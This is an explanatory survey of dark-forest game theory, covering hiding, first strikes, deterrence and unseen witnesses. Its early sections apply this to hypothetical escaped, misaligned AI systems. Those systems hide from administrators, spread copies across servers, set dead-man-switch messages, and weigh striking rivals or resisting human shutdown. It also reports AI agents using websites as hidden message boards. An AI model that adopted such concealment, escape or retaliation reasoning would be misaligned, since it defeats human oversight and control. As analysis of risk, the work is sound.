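# Dark-forest reasoning and capability concealment among rival AI systems

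## What hiding and striking mean between rival AI systems

According to the dark forest argument, an agent should stay hidden and destroy any other agent it detects if being detected invites destruction. The name comes from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), which applies the argument to civilizations in space. Writers including Continuations (2025), in *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, and the pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody have since applied it to artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AI systems far more capable than people. Two older fields are also relevant. Scholars of war between states have long studied hidden weapons, surprise attack and threats of retaliation, and game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose.

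### One system finds another

Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, have each copied themselves onto servers that their makers do not control. Their goals conflict because each would use as much of the world's computing power as it could get, for a purpose the other does not value. A goes through a cloud provider's usage records and finds jobs that stop whenever an administrator logs in, along with some very large files that move to a new account every few days. Human customers do not work that way, so A concludes that another AI system is using the same machines.

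A could strike by deleting B's files or cutting off B's access to the servers. It could contact B and propose dividing the machines between them. It could do nothing, or it could take the discovery as a warning that its own habits might expose it too, and hide better.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calls this choice "the strike question" and sorts the possible answers into striking, collaborating and doing neither, which includes both hiding better and doing nothing. The paper is purely theoretical, and its agents could be civilizations or programs on an open network. Dam defines a weapon as anything that could remove another agent's power to do harm, including a warning that prompts someone else to strike that agent. By that definition, A could attack without breaking into anything, by sending an anonymous message to the cloud provider's security team.

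Dam also uses "locate" in a special sense. One agent has located another when it believes its own attack might damage the other. A has found only traces of B, so it has not located B in this sense. The files in the usage records may be all of B or one copy out of hundreds.

A also does not know what B wants, how strong B is, or whether B found A first. Dam distinguishes a survival-seeker, which wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible, from a hostile, which values removing other agents' power for its own sake. In the model, only the agent itself knows which it is. A cannot tell who else is watching, either. The provider's engineers may be reading the same records, and so may a third AI system that neither A nor B has noticed. Dam calls this last condition an open roster, meaning that no agent knows that its list of the other agents is complete.

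Parts of this case have already happened, although two escaped AI systems with opposed goals remain hypothetical. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four things that people conflate when they describe AI systems as "going rogue". AI systems have broken into computers they had no permission to enter, and they have broken out of environments meant to contain them. Full escape and infiltration by an AI system acting as an insider are still hypothetical in Sourbut's account. AI systems have also left traces online. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that agents built by the AI company OpenAI had spread across more than a dozen obscure websites and used them as hidden message boards. However, human researchers found those traces, and the agents were leaving messages for one another.

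### What counts as a rival

Rival AI systems are AI systems, or groups of copies, that pursue incompatible goals and can harm one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "conflict" for agents with different goals that fail to cooperate, and uses "miscoordination" for agents with the same goal that fail to cooperate. Two delivery robots that serve the same warehouse and block each other's way in a corridor are miscoordinating, but they are not rivals.

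A and B are both misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their makers intended, and each acts for itself and answers to nobody. This is the purest form of the problem and the closest to the dark forest argument.

Copies make it harder to say how many parties there are. Hammond and colleagues point out that anyone who has trained an AI system can easily duplicate it and spread the cost over millions of instances. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and send out a cluster of cheap agents, and one of the participants gets into a defense contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could count as one actor or as eighteen, and it is unclear where the other company's model belongs.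 For some legal purposes, it is enough to trace each action to a responsible human. Where the law has to act on the AI systems themselves, Arbel and colleagues would define an actor as a stable entity with a distinct and coherent set of goals. By that test, even a thousand copies would count as one rival as long as they shared the same goals, and any whose goals diverged would count separately.

Whether copies do stay on the same side depends on why they cooperate. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) contrast two possible reasons. An agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping a copy even when their rewards are opposed, but an agent that helps only because copies happen to share its goals should stop once their interests diverge. Both agents behave the same way until then, so Perrault and Wilder built a simulated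 environment that makes the copies' interests diverge.

In Perrault and Wilder's study, a language model learns that it is one of many instances on a platform. Every instance pays 10 credits a round for its computing, and the platform shuts down any instance whose balance falls below zero. In one version, the model starts with 9 credits and another model with 20, and the first model chooses which package of paid work the two will carry out. The first model must earn at least one credit that round to keep running, while the other can survive without earning any. Perrault and Wilder found that leading models differed substantively in the reasons for their behavior. They also warn that changing how the task is framed can dramatically alter a model's behavior, which limits how far the results apply to other settings.

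AI systems can also be rivals because the people they serve are. If two hostile governments each run a system that does exactly what its government wants, the systems will be at odds. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning AI systems with the people they serve does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

Most published work starts from this last situation and treats the states as the players. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, surveys widely cited studies of AI and security, in which the recurring worry is that one nation will gain a decisive lead over another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how foreign governments might react if the United States were about to acquire AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines whether states could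 deter one another from dangerous AI projects. A smaller group of papers puts humans on one side and an AI system on the other. Work on AI systems acting for themselves against other AI systems has so far been limited to theory, as in Dam's paper, and simulation. Much of what follows about secrecy and attack was therefore first claimed about governments, and applying it to A and B requires a further inference.

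### Striking and threatening to strike back

A first strike is an attack meant to disable a rival that has not attacked. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organization RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes two reasons for making one.

A preemptive attack rests on the belief that the rival is about to attack. RAND's standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker expects the rival to become stronger and would rather fight sooner than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. An AI system A acts preemptively if it attacks B because it sees B preparing to delete A's files tonight. A acts preventively if it attacks B because B, though small and harmless today, is renting more servers every week.

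The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for preventive attacks as well, and writers on AI often do the same. Pruet and colleagues, for instance, imagine a nation that is permanently behind in AI and may try to "preemptively hobble" the leader's systems. In RAND's terms, this strike would be preventive because no attack by the leader is imminent.

A counterforce strike is an attack on a rival's means of fighting back. In nuclear strategy, it targets missile silos and bomber bases instead of cities. Dam's definition of an attack is close to this, because an attack in that model removes the target's power to attack. For A, a counterforce strike would mean taking away B's stolen passwords and server access. Wrecking a project B cares about would hurt B but leave it able to strike back.

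The usual answer to the danger of a counterforce strike is a second-strike capability, meaning forces or copies that would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Nuclear-armed submarines are the classic example. According to Pruet and colleagues, the difficulty of finding these submarines is central to the nuclear deterrence of three NATO countries and Russia. B could do something similar by leaving a message on an outside server that lists the addresses of A's copies and goes to security teams around the world unless B cancels it every morning. If A wiped B out, the message would be sent. A spare copy of B on a disconnected hard drive would survive the strike, but it would not give B a second-strike capability unless it could also harm A.

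Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose A would gain 10 units of whatever it values by destroying B, and would lose 100 if B's message went out. Then A should hold back if it thinks the chance of the message going out is above one in ten. A acts on its own estimate of that chance, so if it has never heard of the message, it will strike, and both will be worse off.

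### Private information and equilibrium

Private information is something one side knows about itself that the other cannot observe. If A and B are rival AI systems, B knows how many copies of itself exist and what it wants, but A has to guess. Hammond and colleagues list private information among the main risk factors for groups of AI systems because it can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict.

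An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In the invented example below, each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by striking, so A should wait. The same holds for B, so peace is an equilibrium, and both prefer it to any other outcome. But if B strikes, A gets nothing by waiting and 1 by striking, so mutual attack is also an equilibrium.

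The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A gives to a strike by B. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − *p*) to A, and striking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is below one half. Above that, A attacks a rival it would have preferred to leave alone, and B may be reasoning the same way about A. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two agents that would prefer peace attack because each fears the other will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same danger between humans, who fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and AI, which anticipates that humans will try to shut it down. In its account, either might strike first although both would rather cooperate.

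With other payoffs, the peaceful equilibrium disappears. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game between human authorities, who can trust an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or try to shut it down, and the AGI, which can cooperate or fight. For one range of payoffs, the only equilibrium is open conflict, even though it badly harms both sides. The game assumes that each player is rational and knows the other's incentives. A and B do not know each other's incentives, and A cannot even be sure that there are only two players.

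### Existence, location and capability

An agent can conceal its existence, its location, or its capabilities, and it can keep one of these secret even if another is discovered.

B's existence was a secret from A until A read the usage records. Such a secret can never be perfectly safe. Dam argues that others could in principle detect an agent because its knowledge needs storage, which takes up physical space, and because the agent is never absolutely cold. An AI system could be detected through its use of disk space, electricity and network traffic. Even so, B may have gone unnoticed for years.

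Missile submarines are protected by the secrecy of their location. Every government knows that they exist and roughly what they carry, but not where they are. A submarine is in one place, but software can run in many places at once, so B's location is a list of machines. A may know three of these machines without knowing whether there are three in total or three thousand.

A rival can also hide its capability while its location is public. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public key cryptography, a method of encryption, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. They think AI could affect such secrets in two opposite ways. A good enough system might work out a rival's technical secret without theft or spying, so the secret would not last as long. But a discovery made inside a small data center may also be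 practically impossible to detect from outside, even for someone who photographs the building every day.

Deterrence works only if the rival knows some of these facts. Submarines would deter nobody if their existence were secret too. B's message to the security teams protects B only if A knows about it, and B can't tell A without revealing its own existence.

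## The dark forest argument, premise by premise

In Liu's novel, Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist, concludes that any civilization that reveals its position will draw an attack from another. He reasons from two axioms and two concepts that the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gave him when she urged him to build a "cosmic sociology". The axioms are that survival is a civilization's first need, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The first concept is the "chain of suspicion", in which one civilization can never know whether a distant second one is peaceful, or whether the second considers the first peaceful. The other is the "technological explosion", in which a weak civilization becomes strong faster than its neighbors can react. The title compares the universe to a forest at night, where armed hunters move silently and shoot anyone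 they find.

Parts of the idea are older. In Murray Leinster's story "First Contact" (1945), a human spaceship and an alien one meet far from home. Neither crew dares to leave, because the other ship might follow it home, and each considers destroying the other ship to protect itself. They finally swap ships, after removing anything that would show the way home.

In "The Great Silence" (1983), the astronomer David Brin reviewed explanations for why nobody has heard from aliens. One was that someone had built probes that copy themselves, spread through the galaxy and destroy any civilization they find. Brin pointed out that this would only have to happen once to silence the galaxy. Sandberg and Armstrong analyzed the scenario with game theory in *Hunters in the dark* (2013) and predicted that even probes that copied themselves slowly would very likely have reached Earth by now. Liu's version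 avoids this difficulty because a civilization can survive in it by keeping quiet.

### Eight premises and their objections

Liu's two axioms alone don't imply that anyone should hide or strike. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou 2026), a reconstruction with computer-checked proofs, shows this by counterexample. Two civilizations that put survival first and share finite matter can still live in peace if, for instance, they can verify each other's intentions or attacks nearly always fail. Ou therefore adds five conditions. The two axioms and these five conditions are the first seven premises below, and the eighth is an assumption about detection that Ou introduces separately.

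1. Survival comes before everything else. No gain from trade or knowledge makes up for extinction. Ou objects that a civilization might accept some risk for the sake of knowledge or moral principle, and might think it wrong to kill a neighbor that could be harmless.

2. Civilizations grow, but resources are finite. One civilization's expansion eventually leaves less for the others. Scarcity gives them something to fight over, but it is also a reason to trade or agree on a boundary. This axiom never enters Ou's mathematics. Its role there is informal: competition plausibly makes other civilizations more likely to become threats.

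3. No authority enforces agreements. A promise of peace is then worth little if breaking it pays. But an enforcer wouldn't have to be very reliable. In Ou's model, if strikes succeed 80% of the time, an enforcer that destroys attackers 64% of the time is enough to make waiting better than striking. A large enough defensive alliance would have the same effect.

4. Nobody can verify another's intentions. A hostile civilization would also claim to come in peace, so the claim proves nothing. Some signals are expensive to fake, however, such as irreversible disarmament or giving away technology. A signal of this kind works if a peaceful sender finds trust worth the price and a hostile sender doesn't.

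5. Messages take too long. Two civilizations 100 light-years apart wait 200 years for each reply. Parties that deal with each other often can cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal the next time, and long delays weaken that threat. But a patient enough civilization would still care about a punishment 200 years away, and some civilizations may be much closer together.

6. A weak civilization may suddenly become strong. Ou replies that human technology has never jumped by orders of magnitude in an instant, while admitting that one civilization is a small sample. There is also a gap between being able to destroy others and wanting to. Ou's model assumes that a civilization that gains the ability will also have the will.

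7. A first strike is likely to succeed. An attack across interstellar distances might instead take an enormous amount of energy, fail and provoke a return strike, or show the attacker's position to others.

8. Silence makes a civilization harder to find. De Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, argues that humanity's probes and growing radio emissions will reveal it sooner or later, so silence only delays the danger. De Vladar also notes a trend in the other direction, since newer technology uses less radio and is making Earth quieter.

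One defense of the fourth premise doesn't depend on lying. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) start from the view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. A visitor can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do as they talk. Signals between stars arrive without any shared context, and replies take too long for the two sides to build one. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that exchanging signals could not produce any meaningful communication.

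Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, are less pessimistic and suggest that a message as simple as "I am not a threat" might be understood. But the receiver would have no reason to believe it without a costly signal.

### Why hide

The case for hiding compares what a civilization risks by broadcasting with what it gains. Suppose that broadcasting raises its chance of detection by *d*, and that detection raises its chance of destruction by *k*. Let *M* be the loss from extinction, *B* the benefit of open contact and *C* the cost of staying hidden. In Ou's derivation, hiding is better when

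*d* × *k* × *M* > *B* + *C*.

For example, suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 1% to 5%, and that detection adds a 10% chance of destruction. The product of *d* and *k* is then 0.004, so hiding is better if extinction is more than 250 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and using resources to hide. A civilization that puts survival first would consider extinction that bad.

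This argument needs only a few of the premises. Survival must matter far more than contact (1), the civilization must be unable to rule out hostile neighbors (4), and silence must work (8). Strikes need to succeed only sometimes. The conclusion holds even if every peaceful civilization would leave its neighbors alone, because the hostile ones are dangerous enough.

Its scope depends on the size of *M*. Rao (2016), in *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, models a species that is sure to stay hidden if it keeps quiet. If it makes contact, either the more advanced species wipes out the other or the two divide their resources in proportion to their technology. The species should never broadcast if annihilation is infinitely bad. If annihilation is very bad but not infinitely so, broadcasting can benefit a species whose technology is advanced relative to its resources, because it can expect a good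 bargain. But a species that has never met another should not assume that it is advanced. Under Rao's assumptions, a few very advanced species pull up the average, and a random species has about a 63% chance of being below it.

De Vladar puts a finite price on the danger and reaches a different conclusion. In this model, aliens are either communicative or belligerent, and humanity doesn't know which kind it faces. Against belligerent aliens, the only equilibrium is for both sides to listen and never broadcast. Between communicative societies that value a real conversation highly enough, mutual silence and mutual broadcasting are both equilibria. De Vladar averages over these possibilities and finds that humanity should broadcast to a fraction of the stars it surveys, roughly

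2(*c* + 1)/*e*,

where *c* is the cost of broadcasting and *e* the cost of being exploited, both measured against the basic gain from detecting a signal. De Vladar sets *c* + 1 at 0.1 to 1 billion euros. For *e* the paper takes ten trillion, about ten times an estimate of what the Iraq war cost. The fraction then comes to between one star in 100,000 and one in 10,000, or 10 to 100 of the million stars in a detailed survey.

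A loss ten times that of the Iraq war is still far smaller than extinction. As *e* grows, the recommended fraction shrinks toward zero, so de Vladar's support for broadcasting depends largely on rejecting the first premise. Oddly, the formula also yields complete silence once the reward for a conversation exceeds about a sixth of *e*, although a larger reward should make broadcasting more attractive. This happens because de Vladar looks for the frequency at which humanity would do equally well whether or not conditions favor broadcasting. Hedging in this way need not give the highest expected payoff.

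Exposure could be dangerous even if no observer wants to be the one who attacks. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, study a planet that many others have discovered. In their game, which Dam summarizes, every observer wants the planet destroyed but would prefer that another observer attack it. As the number of observers grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is here the cost of attacking and *v* the value of having the planet destroyed. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, that chance is close to 90% when there are many observers.

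Navarro and Pereau also find that staying hidden is strictly dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. That result adds less to the argument, because they set the payoffs so that any civilization that reveals itself is destroyed.

### Why strike

A civilization could accept all of this and still leave its neighbors alone. *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, distinguishes fearing that a genocidal civilization may be out there from thinking it rational to become one. The fear alone is reason enough to hide, but an argument for striking has to show that an attack makes the attacker safer.

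A game between two civilizations that have just found each other shows what that requires. Each can either strike or hold, which means not attacking. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the first civilization's payoff first.

| | Second holds | Second strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **First strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both civilizations hold, both survive and get 10. If only one strikes, it survives and gets 8 (10 minus 2 for the attack), while the other is destroyed. If both strike, both suffer heavy damage and get 4.

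Let *h* be the probability that the other civilization holds. Holding is worth 10*h*, and striking is worth 8*h* + 4(1 − *h*), or 4 + 4*h*. Holding is at least as good as striking only if 10*h* ≥ 4 + 4*h*, or *h* ≥ 2/3.

As in the earlier game between A and B, peace and war are both equilibria. Both civilizations prefer peace, but neither can safely choose it unless it is fairly confident that the other will too. If each thinks the other equally likely to hold or strike, the expected payoff is 5 for holding and 6 for striking.

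War is the risk-dominant equilibrium here. In a symmetric game like this one, that means war is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to choose war or peace. A peaceful civilization will strike if it believes the chance of being attacked is greater than one third. For A and B, that threshold was exactly one half, so neither war nor peace was risk-dominant.

The premises about enforcement, verification and growth keep this game from turning into a safer one. An enforcer that took more than 4 from every attacker would make holding the best choice whatever the other civilization did. If the two could verify each other's intentions, they could push *h* above 2/3. Good enough defenses would make holding safe even against an attacker. Sudden growth makes the game more dangerous. If each civilization has a 30% chance of later outgrowing and destroying a neighbor that left it alone,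 mutual holding is worth only 7, less than the 8 from striking a holder, and peace is no longer an equilibrium.

Ou replaces the invented payoffs with a single quantity, the probability *q* that a strike succeeds. A civilization that waits dies if the other's strike succeeds, while one that strikes dies only if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds. If extinction is vastly worse than the cost of an attack, striking is better when the chance that the other will strike exceeds 1 − *q*. That threshold is 10% when strikes succeed 90% of the time and 70% when they succeed 30% of the time.

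Assigning a greater loss to extinction doesn't lower this threshold further, because a failed strike also risks extinction. That weakens a common version of the argument, in which any danger justifies an attack because survival is at stake. It also shows why the case for striking depends so heavily on the seventh premise. If 10% of civilizations are hostile, Ou finds that striking is risk-dominant only when attacks succeed more than 45% of the time.

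Risk dominance matters in practice if players tend toward the safer choice. Ou proves that they do under certain conditions, using a 1993 result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. If each civilization must rely on a slightly inaccurate estimate of how well strikes work, both choose the risk-dominant action.

According to Dam, two 2026 preprints by Kwan Hong Tan also treat the case for striking as conditional. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, a civilization strikes first only above a threshold that depends on its own situation and its rival's, and a dark forest can exist only if first strikes work. *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* simulates civilizations that appear and disappear in a galaxy, and mutual hostility arises only under some conditions.

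Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis reach their pessimistic conclusion less formally. According to Dam, they begin with a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is risk-dominant, and then argue in words that first contact would resemble it. They warn that fear could push both sides into a Hobbesian trap, and that even spreading knowledge of an alien civilization's location would be dangerous. But they add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity ought to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war that is risk-dominant in the game, but they could talk to each other, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument depends on the two civilizations being unable to do so.

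### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

In the novel, the chain of suspicion is supposed to turn a little fear into certainty. Even if I am peaceful, you may attack because you fear me, and I may attack because I fear that you will. We can use the game above to test whether this works.

Suppose that 20% of civilizations attack whatever they find, and that everyone knows this. A peaceful civilization starts by assuming that only the hostile ones will strike. It therefore expects the other civilization to hold with a probability of 80%, which is above 2/3, so it holds. Other peaceful civilizations can reason the same way and also hold. Another round of suspicion therefore leaves the expected chance of attack at 20%.

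If 40% of civilizations are hostile, a peaceful one can put the chance that the other will hold fire at no more than 60%. That is too low, so it strikes. Every other peaceful civilization does the same, and the chance of attack rises to 100%. The chain of suspicion therefore makes attack certain only if the initial chance of attack was already high enough to justify striking.

Under a different assumption, fear grows from almost nothing. Suppose that some peaceful civilizations would strike if they saw a 1% chance of being attacked, others only at 50% or 90%, and that these thresholds are spread evenly. If 20% of civilizations are hostile, the most nervous peaceful ones strike too, which raises the chance of attack to 36%. That frightens more of them into striking, and the chance rises to 49%, then 59%, and eventually to certainty. Ou made this assumption in the first version of the derivation,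 published in April 2026, and concluded that any fear at all would grow this way. Ou withdrew the claim in a September revision because nothing in the premises implies that the thresholds are spread evenly.

Kuusela and Roy simulated this kind of reasoning. Each civilization in their model has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve, and a more advanced civilization can see and attack over a greater distance. An attack always destroys a weaker target within reach and fails against a stronger one. Civilizations can also hide, which makes their technology look less advanced than it is. A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed, and Kuusela and Roy varied the penalty for attacking, which they interpret mainly as a moral one.

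The simulated civilizations reasoned at one of two levels. At level 1, a civilization assumed that the other acted at random. At level 2, it assumed that the other reasoned at level 1, so it had to consider what the other believed about it.

Two civilizations first interacted for 100 steps. When attacking brought a reward, about half of all actions were attacks, mostly by a strong civilization repeatedly hitting a weak one. When attacking brought neither a reward nor a penalty, about a quarter of actions were attacks. When attacking brought even a small penalty, attacks became rare.

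Kuusela and Roy then considered a strong civilization that had reason to think a weaker one might overtake it. If attacking was free, the strong civilization always attacked. If attacking cost 0.1, its choice depended on its level of reasoning. At level 1, it attacked more often the surer it was that the weaker civilization would overtake it. At level 2, it never attacked, because it understood that the weaker civilization would gain nothing by attacking it later.

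In the last experiment, the penalty for attacking was again 0.1, but each civilization thought there was a 50% chance that the other faced no penalty. Some preemptive attacks reappeared, even at level 2. A strong civilization that was fairly sure the other would overtake it attacked up to 23% of the time, although the margin of error was about as large as the effect. The weak civilization hid 30–50% of the time, compared with less than 10% when it knew the other faced a penalty for attacking.

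The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that thinking about the other's thoughts makes the trap worse. When each side knew that the other disliked attacking, deeper reasoning removed all the attacks, and uncertainty about the other's motives brought some back. The model also leaves out much of Liu's story, since its two civilizations know where the other is, cannot communicate, and launch attacks that arrive at once.

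Ou's simulations restore distance and detection. In one, each of 100 civilizations inherits a habit of broadcasting or staying silent, and of striking what it finds or leaving it alone. With 10% of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in all twelve runs. Striking also fell to at most 2% among the peaceful civilizations, although it was risk-dominant in theory. When one civilization found another, the other usually hadn't found it. Striking therefore mostly killed civilizations that posed no immediate danger, while failed attacks brought return strikes and exposed the attacker.

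In Ou's other simulation, civilizations grow at different rates and decide for themselves whether to hide or strike. Peaceful ones attacked 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. These attacks depended on strikes taking very few resources. When Ou made a strike take 100 times as many, the share of discovered civilizations that peaceful ones attacked fell from 36% to 1%. When Ou instead kept all civilizations equally capable and stopped their growth, only about 1% of the established ones broadcast, and none struck first.

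## Unseen third parties and the limits of the case for striking

The games so far had two players, but a dark forest has many inhabitants, most of them hidden. A civilization that has found one neighbor should therefore expect that it has missed others, and one of those might see it attack. A witness that has located the attacker should then destroy it, because the argument's rule is to strike whatever one finds. The witness might not strike, for fear that someone else is watching. The attacker is then safer, but only because the witness doesn't follow the rule.

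### Witnesses to an attack

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, used the history of nuclear deterrence to ask whether one civilization could safely destroy another that might someday threaten it. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify the victim's vital sites, hit them, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third party able and willing to attack it in response. Korhonen combines the four probabilities:

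*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no third party)

An attacker that is 95% sure of each still faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, and one that is 90% sure faces a 34% chance. To judge whether that risk would deter an attacker, Korhonen cites a study that treated the loss of ten cities as a credible deterrent for both the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 7.9% of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1% to 10% of everything might be enough.

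Witnesses matter most where civilizations are close together. If the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilizations, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. News of a young civilization would take 200 years to reach an attacker, and the attack would take at least 200 more to arrive. The victim could use those 400 years to arm itself or settle other worlds. Closer spacing shortens the delay, but it also means more civilizations could see the attack. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's or the attacker's own species. The victim might also be a decoy that a more advanced civilization set up to draw out aggressors.

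Korhonen assumes these probabilities rather than estimating them. The formula also leaves out the danger of doing nothing. A civilization that sees a 50% chance that its neighbor will destroy it might reasonably accept an 18.5% chance of punishment.

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, revises Liu's rule to account for witnesses. According to Dam, who quotes the full text, Yu warns that more advanced civilizations may observe everything a discoverer does. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may bring other hunters looking for the shooter. Under Yu's revised rule, a civilization that discovers another should therefore still hide, by reducing its contact with the outside, but should no longer try to eliminate its neighbor and should not observe it.

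Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* separates hiding from striking in a similar way. Striking becomes less worthwhile as more third parties might see it, while the case for hiding grows stronger as the number of potential attackers rises. In Ou's simulation of growing civilizations, when each strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, peaceful civilizations attacked 14% of those they found, down from 36%. In the simulation with inherited habits, striking persisted only when nobody else could see a strike, 95% of strikes succeeded, and 30% of civilizations were hostile.

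### A crowd that keeps the peace

Unseen civilizations might also be a reason to trust one we can see. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that observing a nearby civilization would suggest that many others exist, because a close neighbor would be an unlikely coincidence if civilizations were rare. Since these others haven't attacked humanity, something may be preventing them from doing so. If both parties to a first contact reason this way, each expects the other to hold its fire, which could give it the confidence to do the same. They then avoid the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis had found in their two-player game.

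Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents the attacks, though the argument depends on the answer. Fear of witnesses would still protect humanity after contact. But if the others haven't noticed Earth, humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of how they would behave once they did. There is also a selection effect, because a civilization already destroyed by its neighbors couldn't make the argument.

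### Dam's model of an open roster

In Korhonen's and Yu's accounts, witnesses punish an attacker, while Jebari and Asker treat the presence of many other agents as a reason to expect peace. Dam allows unseen agents to do harm or good, and asks how large their effect can be before a decision based only on the known neighbor no longer holds. Of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined, ten include no unseen agents.

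Agent A has located agent B and is deciding how to act. Time is divided into a first step and *n* later ones. A commits to one of three courses: striking B in every step for as long as B exists, collaborating with B, or doing neither. A is a survival-seeker, so it compares the courses by expected survival time, which is the expected number of steps that begin while A still exists.

The roster is open, so A can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby. Unseen agents may attack A, strike B or help A survive. If A and B are AI systems, these agents could include human authorities. They may act regardless of what A does or in response to it. Responses take time to arrive, but one from an undetected agent nearby could arrive as early as the next step.

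Suppose that A compares two courses, neither of which it has observed would destroy it, and works out which is better if no unseen agent acts. Dam proves that this course remains better, whatever else A believes, as long as

*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

The symbols mean the following:

- *w* is the probability A gives to an unseen agent acting, whether by attacking A, striking B or helping A.
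- *m* is the margin, the number of extra steps A expects from the better course if no unseen agent acts.
- *a* is the probability that A gets through a step in which nobody attacks it.
- *n* is the number of later steps, which must be at least two.

Above this limit, some beliefs favor the other course.

The term *a*(*n* − 1) measures how much unseen agents could reverse the comparison. Nobody attacks A in the first step, so A is certain to be there at its start and is there at the start of the next step with probability *a*. Either course therefore gives A more than 1 + *a* steps in all. In the worst case, an unseen agent destroys A soon after A chooses the course that looked better, but would have protected A almost perfectly if A had chosen the other. A then loses nearly *a* in each of the remaining *n* − 1 steps. At the limit, an expected gain of (1 − *w*)*m* equals an expected loss of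 *wa*(*n* − 1).

### Striking a known aggressor

In Dam's main example, the case for striking looks as strong as it could be. A knows that B will attack it in every later step and that each attack has a 99% chance of destroying A. A's strikes destroy B 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9.

With two later steps, A is present for the first of three steps and has a 90% chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. If it neither strikes nor collaborates, B attacks, and A's chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. If A strikes, that chance is about 0.730, mostly because the first strike usually removes B before B can attack. A therefore expects to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. The margin is 0.722, and the limit is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

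The limit falls as A looks further ahead. The margins for the longer periods below follow from Dam's numbers.

| Later steps (*n*) | Margin for striking (*m*) | Possible reversal, *a*(*n* − 1) | Highest *w* at which striking stays better whatever else A believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

Even with B gone, A has a 10% chance of perishing in each step, so removing B never gains A much more than seven steps. A good enough unseen protector could gain it almost 180. A longer period also gives unseen agents more time to act. If each step carried an independent 1% chance that one would act, the total chance over the period would be about 2% in the first row, far below the limit, and 87% in the last, far above it.

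For every course, the limit is below one half. The better course gives A at most 1 + *a* + *a*(*n* − 1) steps, and that would require near-perfect safety after the first step. The other course gives A more than 1 + *a*. The margin is therefore smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), the amount by which unseen agents could make the other course better. Even against this aggressor, doing neither is better than striking under some belief that gives an unseen agent an even chance of acting.

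### Assumptions that raise the limit

The steep fall over long periods comes from the possibility of nearly perfect help. If A assumes that no unseen agent will help it, the limit for striking the aggressor is 0.471 over two later steps and 0.474 over two hundred. If A assumes only that any help would be imperfect, the limit rises but stays below one half.

Collaboration can do better than neither striking nor collaborating. Suppose B returns A's collaboration, which guarantees that A survives any step in which nobody attacks it. Over sixty later steps, the limit for collaborating rather than doing neither is 0.459 if unseen agents might help and 0.85 if they won't. The limit is higher without outside help because doing neither then can't match the protection that B provides.

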